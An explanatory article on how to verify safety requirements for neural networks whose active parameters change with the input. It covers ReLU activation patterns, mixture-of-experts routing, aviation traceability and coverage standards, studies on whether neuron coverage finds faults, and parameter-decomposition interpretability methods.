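# Verifying safety requirements for neural networks whose active parameters change with the input

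## What is verified, and what it means for parameters to activate

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many multiplications, additions and simple switching steps. Engineers choose the sequence of these steps, and a training procedure adjusts the constants in them, called parameters, until the outputs fit example data. Where a wrong output can injure someone, the system's developers and the authority that approves it need evidence that the network meets its safety requirements. A safety requirement is a statement that must hold for every input in a specified set, such as "the output never exceeds 1".

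In ordinary software, part of that evidence comes from the structure of the code, because an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines that fulfil it. This is harder with a neural network, because nobody wrote its parameters with a requirement in mind, and which parameters affect the output depends on the input. In a small network, individual neurons switch on and off. In many large language models, a component called a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a handful of sub-networks out of hundreds and leaves the others idle.

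### A network and a requirement

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A common choice for the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. Any ReLU network of this type computes a continuous piecewise linear function, as defined in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025). For two inputs and one output, the function's graph is a surface of flat pieces that meet without gaps.

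A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show most of what follows:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the possible inputs fill a square with sides of length 1. The requirement is y ≤ 1. Neuron 1 has weights 1 and −1, neuron 2 has weights −1 and 1, and the output neuron gives each of them weight 1. These six weights and three biases, all zero, are the network's nine parameters. For the input x1 = 0.8, x2 = 0.3, the sums in neurons 1 and 2 are 0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the second into zero, so y = 0.5.

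To prove anything about a network, one first has to write the requirement as a formula. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the standard form. The network is a function f, X is the set of allowed inputs, and ψ is a condition on the output:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

In the example, X is the square and ψ is "y ≤ 1". An x in X for which ψ fails is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the requirement. Verification programs usually search for a counterexample, and proving that none exists proves the requirement.

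Writing the formula is easy for the example and for some control systems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin mention ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose inputs are physical quantities that an engineer can put limits on. It is much harder for camera images. "The network recognises every pedestrian" has no formula over pixel values, because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers have mostly turned to a substitute called local robustness, which requires the network to assign class c to every input within a distance ε of an input x0 that it correctly classifies as c. For text, the distance can be the number of tokens that differ. Local robustness is precise and useful for studying small disturbances, but it covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen inputs, so proving it does not prove that the network recognises every pedestrian.

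### Activation patterns and linear regions

A ReLU neuron is on when the sum it receives is positive and off otherwise. The two sums in the example are each other's negatives, so they can never both be positive:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 greater than x2 | x1 − x2 |
| off | on | x2 greater than x1 | x2 − x1 |
| off | off | x1 equal to x2 | 0 |
| on | on | none | – |

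Exactly one neuron is on at each point of the square except on the diagonal, a line with no area. Together, the rows of the table also show that the requirement holds. The output is the distance between x1 and x2, which is at most 1 because both inputs are between 0 and 1. The requirement holds with no margin, since the output is exactly 1 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Raising the bias of neuron 2 from 0 to 0.1 doesn't change the output for the input (0.8, 0.3), because the sum in neuron 2 rises from −0.5 to −0.4 and ReLU still turns it into zero. For (0.3, 0.8), the output rises from 0.5 to 0.6. For (0, 1), it rises from 1 to 1.1, which violates the requirement y ≤ 1. In the original network, each neuron's parameters affect the output on one half of the square, so whether the bias of neuron 2 "belongs to" this requirement depends on the input.

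The on-off list for a given input is called its activation pattern. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) defines it as a vector with one entry per ReLU neuron, 1 for on and 0 for off. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) also covers neuron functions with more than one bend, where each neuron's entry records which straight piece of its function applies. A network with m ReLU neurons has 2^m conceivable patterns, though some may never occur, like the one in the fourth row of the table.

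Once the pattern is fixed, the network only multiplies and adds, because each neuron that is on passes its sum along and each neuron that is off contributes zero. The whole network then computes one linear formula, possibly with a constant term. The set of inputs that share a pattern is called a linear region. Each neuron adds one inequality to the region's description, either "this sum is positive" or "this sum is not". *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that, for networks of any depth, the region is a polyhedron with as many inequalities as there are ReLU neurons. The region is also convex, so the straight line between any two inputs in it stays inside it. The example has two triangular regions, plus the diagonal as a degenerate third.

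As *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* notes, neighbouring activation patterns can yield the same formula. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, although one neuron is on for positive x and the other for negative x. Some would count this as a single linear region, but counting one region per pattern is more convenient for verification because a program can read the formula directly off the pattern.

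### Experts and early exits

Selective activation also happens in much larger units. In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many sub-networks, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, and let W be the router's own parameters, with one row per expert. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, a study of robustness guarantees for such models, write the selection as

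p = softmax(W h), S = the K experts with the highest values in p

where softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This is top-K routing. The layer's output is a weighted sum over the experts, which *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives as

output = G1 E1(h) + G2 E2(h) + … + GN EN(h)

Here Ei(h) is the output of expert i, and the weight Gi is zero for every expert outside S, so the computer can skip those experts. Suppose K is 2 and four experts receive the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the first two run. If the router rescales their values to add up to 1, as many do, the weights are about 0.57 and 0.43. If a slightly different token changes the second and third values to 0.24 and 0.26, the third expert runs instead of the second, and the output can jump. ReLU networks do not jump like this because their flat pieces meet at the edges.

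Real routers differ from the textbook formula in ways that matter for reasoning about them. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, adds a correction bias to each expert's score before selecting the top 16. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, this bias affects which experts run but not how much weight each one's output gets. In the DeepSeek-V4 models, the first three mixture-of-experts layers have no learned selection. Instead, according to the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed hash function (a rule that spreads its inputs evenly over a set of slots) maps the token's identity to its experts. The experts that those layers will use are therefore known in advance for every token in the vocabulary.

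These networks use only a small share of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion per token, about 3 percent. Each of its 61 layers has one shared expert that always runs and 384 routed experts, of which 6 run per token. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to choose those 6 in a single layer. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, with 16 of 896 routed experts running per token. Mistral Large 4, a newer release, activates 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026).

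The "active" parameters in these figures include many that run for every token, as well as those selected by the input. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) breaks down the count for a smaller model with 31.7 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active per token, or 3.75 billion including the input embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers). The six routed experts chosen in each of its 23 mixture-of-experts layers account for only about 1.4 billion of the 3.31 billion. The other 1.9 billion or so, in attention, shared experts, the output layer and other parts, run for every token.

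Inside a chosen expert, the finer kind of switching may continue. The experts in the 31.7-billion-parameter model use a squared ReLU, so their neurons are on or off in the exact sense of an activation pattern. Kimi K3 uses a smooth function instead. For a neuron with gate value g and second input u, its output is

4 tanh(g/4) σ(g) × 25 tanh(u/25)

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The output shrinks towards zero as g becomes strongly negative, but it equals zero only if g or u is exactly zero. Researchers who speak of "active neurons" in such a model have to pick a threshold, and the tidy division of inputs into linear regions is lost.

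Early exits make the depth of the computation vary. Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks*, review 163 publications from computer vision and sensor fusion, 65 of them on this technique. The designer cuts the network into blocks and attaches a small extra classifier after one or more of them. Each of these produces a probability yc for every class c, and a widely used rule measures how undecided the prediction is by its entropy:

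H(y) = sum over all classes c of yc log(1/yc)

If H(y) is at or below a threshold τ, the network returns that prediction and the later blocks never run. With two classes and natural logarithms, the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.06, while 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.61. With τ = 0.3, the network stops early on the first image and runs the next block on the second. The rule is mainly meant to save computation on easy inputs. It can also improve accuracy, since later blocks sometimes turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, an effect Montello and colleagues describe as overthinking. However, the rule is a problem for safety because it relies on the network's confidence, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong.

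### One function, many paths

Neurons, experts and exits together determine each input's execution path, the parts of the network used on it. A function assigns an output to each input, and its definition may have several cases. The example network, "x1 − x2 if x1 is greater, x2 − x1 otherwise", computes the distance between two numbers and is one function with two cases. A routed network whose parameters no longer change is also one function, with far more cases. Its router computes the selection from the input with fixed parameters, so the same input takes the same path and yields the same output. Wang and colleagues conclude that routing turns a model into different functions for different inputs, so that a guarantee computed as if there were one fixed function loses its basis. This is a fair description of what runs on the hardware, but it goes too far as a statement about what there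 is to verify.

A requirement of the form "for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds" mentions only f, so it keeps its meaning however many paths f contains. This is not true of a requirement about a particular parameter. Exchanging the two neurons of the example, or doubling the incoming weights of one and halving its outgoing weight, leaves f unchanged, but a sentence such as "neuron 2 keeps the output below 1 when x2 is greater" may become false or refer to different numbers. Tracing a requirement to the parameters that fulfil it is difficult for the same reason. The difficulty that Wang and colleagues identified concerns methods of proof, which must account for every path that inputs in X can take.

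The claim that a network is one fixed function has exceptions, and an engineer has to rule them out for the system at hand. Language models usually draw the next token at random. Their fixed function maps the text so far to the probabilities of the next token, so a requirement on the drawn text becomes a statement about probability. Montello and colleagues report that some early-exit systems also adjust their path to the available computing budget or to conditions in the environment. The budget is then an input, and X has to include it.

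The least obvious exception is rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can depend on which other requests the machine is processing. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek's engineers wanted each token's output to be identical to the last bit regardless of the token's position in a batch of requests, so they had to replace NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication library, which cannot guarantee this. Without such work, a rounding difference could change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen, so one user's request could affect which experts process another user's text.

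### Testing, verification and certification

A test runs the network on one input and checks the result. Formal verification, usually just called verification, proves the requirement for every input in X. In the flawed version of the example, where neuron 2 has a bias of 0.1, the output exceeds 1 only in a triangle at the corner (0, 1), where x2 is more than 0.9 greater than x1. The triangle covers one two-hundredth of the square, so a hundred tests at random points would miss it about 61 percent of the time. Verification could not prove the requirement, because it is false for the inputs in that triangle.

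Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a product meets the safety rules, based on the evidence those rules require. A proof that y ≤ 1 may be part of that evidence, but it doesn't establish that 1 was the right limit or that X contains every input the sensors will deliver. Machine-learning researchers, including Wang and colleagues, also use "certification" to mean computing a guarantee around a single input, which produces a "certificate" without involving any authority.

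Several methods can provide evidence that a network meets a requirement. Engineers can trace requirements to parts of the network and measure how much of its structure their tests exercise. Interpretability researchers try to explain what the active parts compute. Verification programs prove output requirements mathematically, sampling methods derive guarantees from many randomised runs, and monitors compare activation patterns in operation with those seen earlier. Tracing and explanation depend on parts having stable roles, so they are the most affected when the active parameters change with the input. Proofs about outputs do not depend on stable roles, but they become harder as the number of possible paths through the network grows.

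## Tracing requirements to parameters and measuring test coverage

Aviation authorities judge the software on board aircraft mainly against the standard DO-178C. Under DO-178C, developers provide two kinds of evidence based on the program's structure. Traceability is the set of documented links, in both directions, between each requirement and the design, code and tests that fulfil it. Structural coverage is the share of the program's structure that the tests have exercised. The standard is for programs that people write line by line, and both kinds of evidence are much weaker when a training procedure produced the program.

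### Requirements, code and tests in ordinary software

The chain starts with a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do, such as "warn the crew when the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up". Engineers refine it into low-level requirements, which the standard defines as requirements "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information" (quoted in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018). For the warning, a low-level requirement could be "the function gear_warning returns true if the altitude is below 500 feet and the gear is up". A programmer writes the function and puts the requirement's number in a comment above it, and testers link their tests to the same number.

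A trace proves little by itself, since a programmer can label the wrong code with the right requirement number. Engineers learn mainly from missing links. If no code refers to a requirement, someone probably forgot to implement it, and code that refers to no requirement may be superfluous or, worse, add a function that nobody wanted. DO-178C doesn't prescribe the order of work, so a team could write the links last, as long as the finished requirements, code and tests are consistent with each other.

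Structural coverage is a second way to find unwanted functions. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, run them and look for code that never ran. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain that such code may contain an unintended function, or that the requirements or tests may have a gap. DO-178C uses three measures, the strictest of which is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For the code "if the altitude is below 500 feet and the gear is up, warn the crew", they work out as follows:

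| Measure | What the tests must do | Tests that are enough here |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | run every statement | low with gear up |
| Decision coverage | make every decision come out both true and false | low with gear up; high with gear down |
| MC/DC | also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | low with gear up; low with gear down; high with gear up |

If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the tests in the first two rows would still pass, because both versions warn when the aircraft is low with its gear up and stay silent when it is high with its gear down. The MC/DC test "low with gear down" would trigger a false warning and expose the mistake. DO-178C sorts software into levels A to E by how bad a failure would be, and requires MC/DC only at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Level B requires decision coverage, Level C requires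 statement coverage, and Level D requires none of the three.

### Why parameters do not trace to requirements

A neural network's parameters can't be traced to a high-level requirement in this way, because a training algorithm sets their values. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map these values to specific functions. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, says that layers, neurons and weights don't reflect decisions someone made to meet a requirement, as lines of conventional code do.

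Aravantinos and Diehl think the problem starts earlier, with the low-level requirements. They argue that engineers use a network precisely because they can't break "recognise pedestrians" down into steps precise enough to program. This is convincing for camera images but less so for networks that replace a known algorithm. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a network that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Engineers could write low-level requirements for that function, but they still could not trace them to weights, because nothing in training makes the network divide the computation the way the old program did.

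A parameter also tends to serve many behaviours at once. In *DeepXplore*, which introduced coverage measurement for neurons, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons on pairs of images. On average, about 84 neurons were active per image. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common, and two images of different digits had 46. Pei and colleagues reasonably took the difference as evidence that different digits trigger different rules, but more than half of the neurons active on one digit were also active on another. An engineer who traced "recognise an 8" to its active neurons would find many of them again under "recognise a 4". Traces are meant to reveal missing links, but so much overlap would usually hide them.

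Whether a parameter matters can also depend on the input, as with the bias of neuron 2 in the two-neuron example. In ordinary code, a line inside an "if" matters only when the condition is true, but a programmer wrote that condition and it has a clear meaning, such as "the gear is up". The condition that switches a neuron on is an inequality over the outputs of earlier neurons, and training chose its constants too. A trace from the requirement to the bias would therefore have to include the set of inputs on which the bias matters, and in a deep network that set depends on most of the other parameters.

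### Full coverage of a faulty network

Structural coverage fails because the program that runs a network is a short piece of code that multiplies, adds and applies the neuron function repeatedly with different constants. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the systems they tested, one randomly picked input ran all of the code but activated less than 10 percent of the neurons. With ten inputs, code coverage was 100 percent for all 15 networks, while neuron coverage ranged from 0.3 to 33.1 percent.

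Bezzecchi and colleagues say 100 percent coverage is easy to reach because every input exercises all neurons to some degree. That is true of the arithmetic in a conventional network, where the computer calculates every neuron's sum even if ReLU then sets it to zero. In a mixture of experts, the experts that aren't selected for an input don't run at all. Tests still cover the code quickly, because the experts in a layer normally run the same code with different parameters. Developers could instead treat the parameters as a configuration file, for which DO-178C has its own rules, but they would then have to verify all the behaviour the file causes. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small tables but impossible for large networks.

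Another idea is to count each neuron as a branch. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) note that a single test satisfies MC/DC if the neuron function is smooth, such as the arctangent, because the program then has no if-then-else. With ReLU, every neuron has an if-then-else that checks whether its sum is positive. Cheng and colleagues call MC/DC intractable in this case because the number of possible branchings grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

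The point about smooth functions is right, but the claim about ReLU overstates what MC/DC requires. Each ReLU decision has only one condition, so the tests only have to switch every neuron on at least once and off at least once. Some of these two goals per neuron may be hard or impossible to reach, but their number isn't exponential. The exponential number comes from path coverage, a stricter measure that requires tests to run every combination of branches, which in a ReLU network means every activation pattern that can occur.

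Even path coverage can miss a simple fault. Take the two-neuron example and change the output weight of neuron 2 from 1 to 3:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 3 ReLU(x2 − x1)

| Input (x1, x2) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | y | Is y ≤ 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | on | off | 0.8 | yes |
| (0.1, 0.2) | off | on | 0.3 | yes |
| (0.5, 0.5) | off | off | 0 | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | 3 | no |

The tests (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2) switch each neuron on once and off once, which satisfies MC/DC. Adding (0.5, 0.5) covers every activation pattern that can occur. All three tests pass, yet the input (0, 1) gives y = 3. The requirement fails wherever x2 exceeds x1 by more than a third, which is two-ninths of the square. Ten random tests would have about a 92 percent chance of exposing the fault. The three covering tests miss it because a passing test at a low point of a pattern's linear formula does not show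 how high the formula goes.

Ordinary code can contain the same fault, because coverage doesn't guarantee correct results there either. But a reviewer who finds a factor of 3 in a conventional function can check the low-level requirement and see that it should be 1. No document specifies what a trained network's weights should be, so a reviewer has no reason to suspect a weight of 3. Structural coverage was meant to be used with traces and reviews, which are unavailable for a trained network.

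### How many combinations of experts there are

Path coverage was at least possible in the example, with its three patterns. Qwen1.5-MoE, a fairly small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 24 layers with 60 selectable experts each, and the router picks 4 of them per token. The number of possible choices in one layer is

(60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 487,635

and over all 24 layers

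487,635^24 ≈ 3 × 10^136

combinations for a single token. Tests with a trillion tokens could visit at most 10^12 of them. A text of several tokens multiplies the count again, since each token takes its own path.

This count includes every conceivable combination, and most may never occur. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) recorded which expert scored highest in each layer for each token, and found that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths. The concentration appeared in a model whose layers select experts independently, and was stronger in a variant designed to constrain the paths. Tests on typical text may therefore cover much of what typical text uses. This is only partly reassuring for a safety requirement, which must hold for every allowed input, because the researchers measured the concentration only on the text they ran. An unusual input can take an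 untested path, and even a path that was tested can contain an undetected fault, as in the faulty example, because many different inputs share it.

### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

Researchers responded to the failure of code coverage by measuring neurons instead. Pei and colleagues defined neuron coverage as

(neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

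They set t to 0.75 for their comparison with code coverage. Where layers differ in range, they rescale each layer's outputs so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With this rescaling, the faulty example reaches full coverage of its two hidden neurons for any threshold below 1. On the input (0.1, 0.2), the hidden layer's outputs of 0 and 0.1 become 0 and 1.

Later measures, such as k-multisection neuron coverage, are more demanding. This one divides each neuron's output range into k intervals and requires a test that reaches each interval. With ten intervals, it would expose the fault, because some test would have to bring the output of neuron 2 to at least 0.9 and y to at least 2.7. But it still covers each neuron separately. Consider y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) with the requirement y ≤ 1.5. Tests that vary each input from 0 to 1 while holding the other at 0 reach every interval of both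 neurons, but y never exceeds 1, so they miss the violation at (1, 1), where y = 2.

Other measures track whether tests push neurons beyond their usual range. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), this is because states that familiar inputs rarely cause are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar ones. This is plausible, but experiments are needed to determine whether coverage correlates with faults.

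DeepXplore, a program built by Pei and colleagues, takes several networks trained for the same task and changes an input step by step to make them disagree and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so testers don't have to label every input by hand. One driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version. Starting from 2,000 inputs per network, the program found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of the 15 networks.

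It is much less clear that coverage contributed to this success. Pei and colleagues ran the search on handwritten digits with and without the coverage goal, three times each. Adding the goal raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in the first run and by similar amounts in the others. The images did become more varied, which Pei and colleagues consider more important than the count because many failing images can have the same cause. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues, more sceptically, that adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a network err) occur throughout the space that coverage criteria divide into cells, so a search aimed at errors will find them whether or not it also raises coverage.

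Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested how neuron coverage relates to the quality of a test suite. They added a term that rewards activating more neurons to two standard methods for producing adversarial examples. By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, which recognised digits and objects or steered a car. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the share of successful attacks, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 of 64 correlations negative.

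Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless. They point out that researchers have also questioned the link between coverage and defects in ordinary software. Some of the negative correlations may come from their set-up rather than from coverage itself, because adding a second objective to an attack often makes it worse at the first.

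*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) selected subsets of existing tests, correlated several coverage measures with the number of faults in each subset, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to neurons. As *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) explains in describing a tool called DeepCover, neurons in one layer serve as the conditions and a neuron in the next layer serves as the decision. One such measure, Sign-Sign Coverage, requires pairs of tests in which a single condition neuron switches and the decision neuron switches with it. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried it on 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so the sets with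 more error-causing images tended to have lower coverage. This was a small experiment with one network and one kind of attack.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), however, found that test sets failed more often when they covered more critical pathways, which are chains of neurons that contribute strongly to a decision. The correlation was positive for all the models and methods it examined, on two small image collections. Chains of neurons may well be a better unit of coverage than single neurons. But the method is meant to locate a fault after tests have failed, and an authority needs to know what to conclude when they pass.

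The measures are also less reliable than a percentage suggests. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines NLC, a leading measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though there are more tests. NLC's developers proposed counting a test only if it raises the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the example, the final value is 62.5 if the tests with outputs 5 and −5 come first, and 100 if they come last. In the paper's experiments, the order alone lowered the result by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot tell from its value when they can stop.

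Most of this evidence comes from image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues extended it to language models such as Llama-2, BERT and T5, none of which routes tokens to experts. They measured coverage on a set of texts, then added texts altered to cause errors or texts with harmless noise. The error-causing texts raised coverage by 0.32 percent more than the noise did. For models of the Llama type, the measure that counts neurons outside their usual range rose by 0.221 with error-causing texts and 0.216 with noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all the increase came from the texts being new. At a low threshold, BERT had 100 percent neuron coverage before they added anything.

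Coverage did better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, it ranked sets of varied texts above sets made by slightly altering a few originals, as Ren and colleagues expected. They took this comparison from the paper that introduced NLC, and Kim and colleagues object to it because a more varied set need not have higher coverage. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more error-causing texts, 4.56 percent more according to the abstract and 3.35 percent according to the introduction. An authority could reasonably treat low coverage as a sign that the tests are too similar and ask for others, but it could not conclude from high coverage that a requirement holds.

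### Traces that remain possible

Because requirements cannot be traced to parameters, Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing them to what engineers do control, namely the training data, the network's architecture and the settings of the training procedure. Linking data directly to a requirement would often be too coarse. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in urban areas, every image is urban, and linking them all to the requirement does not justify any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore insert a list of situations, called a domain coverage model, between the data and the requirement, with entries such as "one-way street" and "roundabout". Each image is traced to an entry and each entry to the requirement. An entry without images shows that data are missing, much as a requirement without code shows that code is missing in ordinary software.

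Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the decisions behind the architecture and training settings, which engineers find largely by trial and error. Each version of the network is linked to the previous version and to its score on an agreed quality measure, so a reviewer can check that every change was an improvement. They admit that a developer could cheat by presenting the last attempt as the first. SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and they appended the reviews to it. One reviewer, who liked much of the proposal, objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its high-level requirement.

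An experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports the reviewer's point. They trained several networks of different sizes on the same data to suggest manoeuvres for a car on a highway. When another vehicle is on the left, the network must not suggest a high speed towards the left, and Cheng and colleagues had checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvre. They then computed the highest leftward speed that each network could suggest in that situation. It ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second across five networks, although the links from requirement to data would have been the same for all five. Cheng and colleagues concluded that formal analysis should replace MC/DC, and that engineers should try to link individual neurons to recognisable features, which is a task for interpretability research.

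Traces to data are still useful for other purposes. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe records that run from the raw data through the training runs to the delivered network, as European guidance now expects. An investigator can use these records to search the data and the training for the cause of an anomaly. An auditor can use them to confirm that the network on the aircraft is the one the developers tested, which is important because versions can get mixed up when a system goes through many training runs.

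Dmitriev and colleagues show that part of the original chain also survives. A trained network consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can implement without further information, so they treat the network itself as the low-level requirements. The code on the aircraft then traces to the network, and conventional methods can check that the code multiplies the right numbers in the right order. The link from the network up to the high-level requirement is still missing. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements in Level D software, because its failure has only minor effects, so they conclude that a network can meet the existing standard at that level. Its developers still have to test it against every high-level requirement. The argument doesn't carry over to higher levels, where a failure would do more harm.

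Engineers can also trace a requirement to a whole component, and design the system so that a simple component enforces it. If a line of ordinary code after the faulty network replaces y by the smaller of y and 1, the requirement y ≤ 1 traces to that line, whichever neurons are active. Two tests of the line, one with y above 1 and one with y below it, cover both of its branches. This enforces the limit but doesn't correct the network. For the input (0.2, 0.6), the network computes 1.2 and the system returns 1, although the distance between the two numbers is 0.4. Cofer describes a more elaborate arrangement from a collision-avoidance demonstration, in which separate software assesses the flight path a neural network proposes and can switch to a backup planner. Such arrangements work for requirements that simple code can check. They don't work for "Recognise every pedestrian", because code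 that could detect a missed pedestrian would itself have to recognise pedestrians.

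## Explaining what the active parameters do

Cheng and colleagues wanted engineers to link individual neurons to recognisable features. But neurons are poor units for this, because one neuron usually takes part in several unrelated computations and one computation often spreads over many neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned, have therefore looked for other units. If they could find parts with stable roles and identify the inputs on which each part matters, engineers could link requirements to those parts, restoring the missing trace.

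### Splitting the weights into components

One approach is parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write all of a network's parameters as one long list of numbers, θ, and look for lists of the same length, called components, such that

θ = P1 + P2 + … + PC

The components should add up to the original, be specialised so that only a few are needed on any one input, and be simple, meaning that their weight matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one computes a single number from its inputs, and each of its outputs is a fixed multiple of that number.

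In the two-neuron example, suppose component A contains neuron 1's weights (1, −1) and zeros for neuron 2, while component B contains neuron 2's weights (−1, 1) and zeros for neuron 1. The two components add up to the original weights. On the input (0.8, 0.3), removing B changes the sum in neuron 2 from −0.5 to 0. ReLU returns zero in both cases, so A alone gives the correct output of 0.5. On (0.3, 0.8), B alone is enough. The weights could instead be split by input, with one component for x1 and one for x2. These components also add up to the original weights, but the network needs both of them on almost every input.

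In a larger network nobody can see the split, so a program has to find it by training. For each input, Braun and colleagues' program estimates how much each component contributes to the output, then runs the network with only the sum of the k components that contribute most. It then adjusts the components to bring this output closer to the original network's, while keeping the sum of all components close to θ and their ranks low. The user has to guess k, and every component takes as much memory as the whole network.

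Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and train small auxiliary networks to predict each piece's importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1. The program then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, and a piece with g = 0 shrinks by a random amount. Training pushes every g towards zero but also penalises any change in the output, so a piece should keep a high g only if the output suffers without it. In the example, B can have g = 0 on the input (0.8, 0.3), because the sum in neuron 2 is then −0.5r and ReLU turns it into zero for every r.

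The example also exposes a gap in this method. The example's weight matrix has rank one, since both neurons receive x1 − x2, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. A single piece that is important on every input therefore scores as well as A and B, one of which is important on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in practice, with some pieces taking part in two unrelated computations depending on the sign of the number they received. The paper adds a penalty of log2(1 + n) for each use of a piece, where n is the number of inputs in the batch on which the piece is important. With 1,000 inputs, half on each side of the diagonal, the penalty per input is log2(1001), or 9.97, for the single piece and log2(501), or 8.97, for A and B, so training would now favor the split.

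### From toy networks to a language model

Braun and colleagues started with networks small enough that they had a good idea of the right answer. One network compresses 40 input features into 10 numbers and then reconstructs them. The program found one component per feature, pointing in almost exactly the right direction but about 6 percent too short. Another network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so some neurons have to contribute to more than one function. The program also found a component for each function. When the researchers removed half of all components but kept the one for the active input, the output barely changed. However, some components also contained part of a second function.

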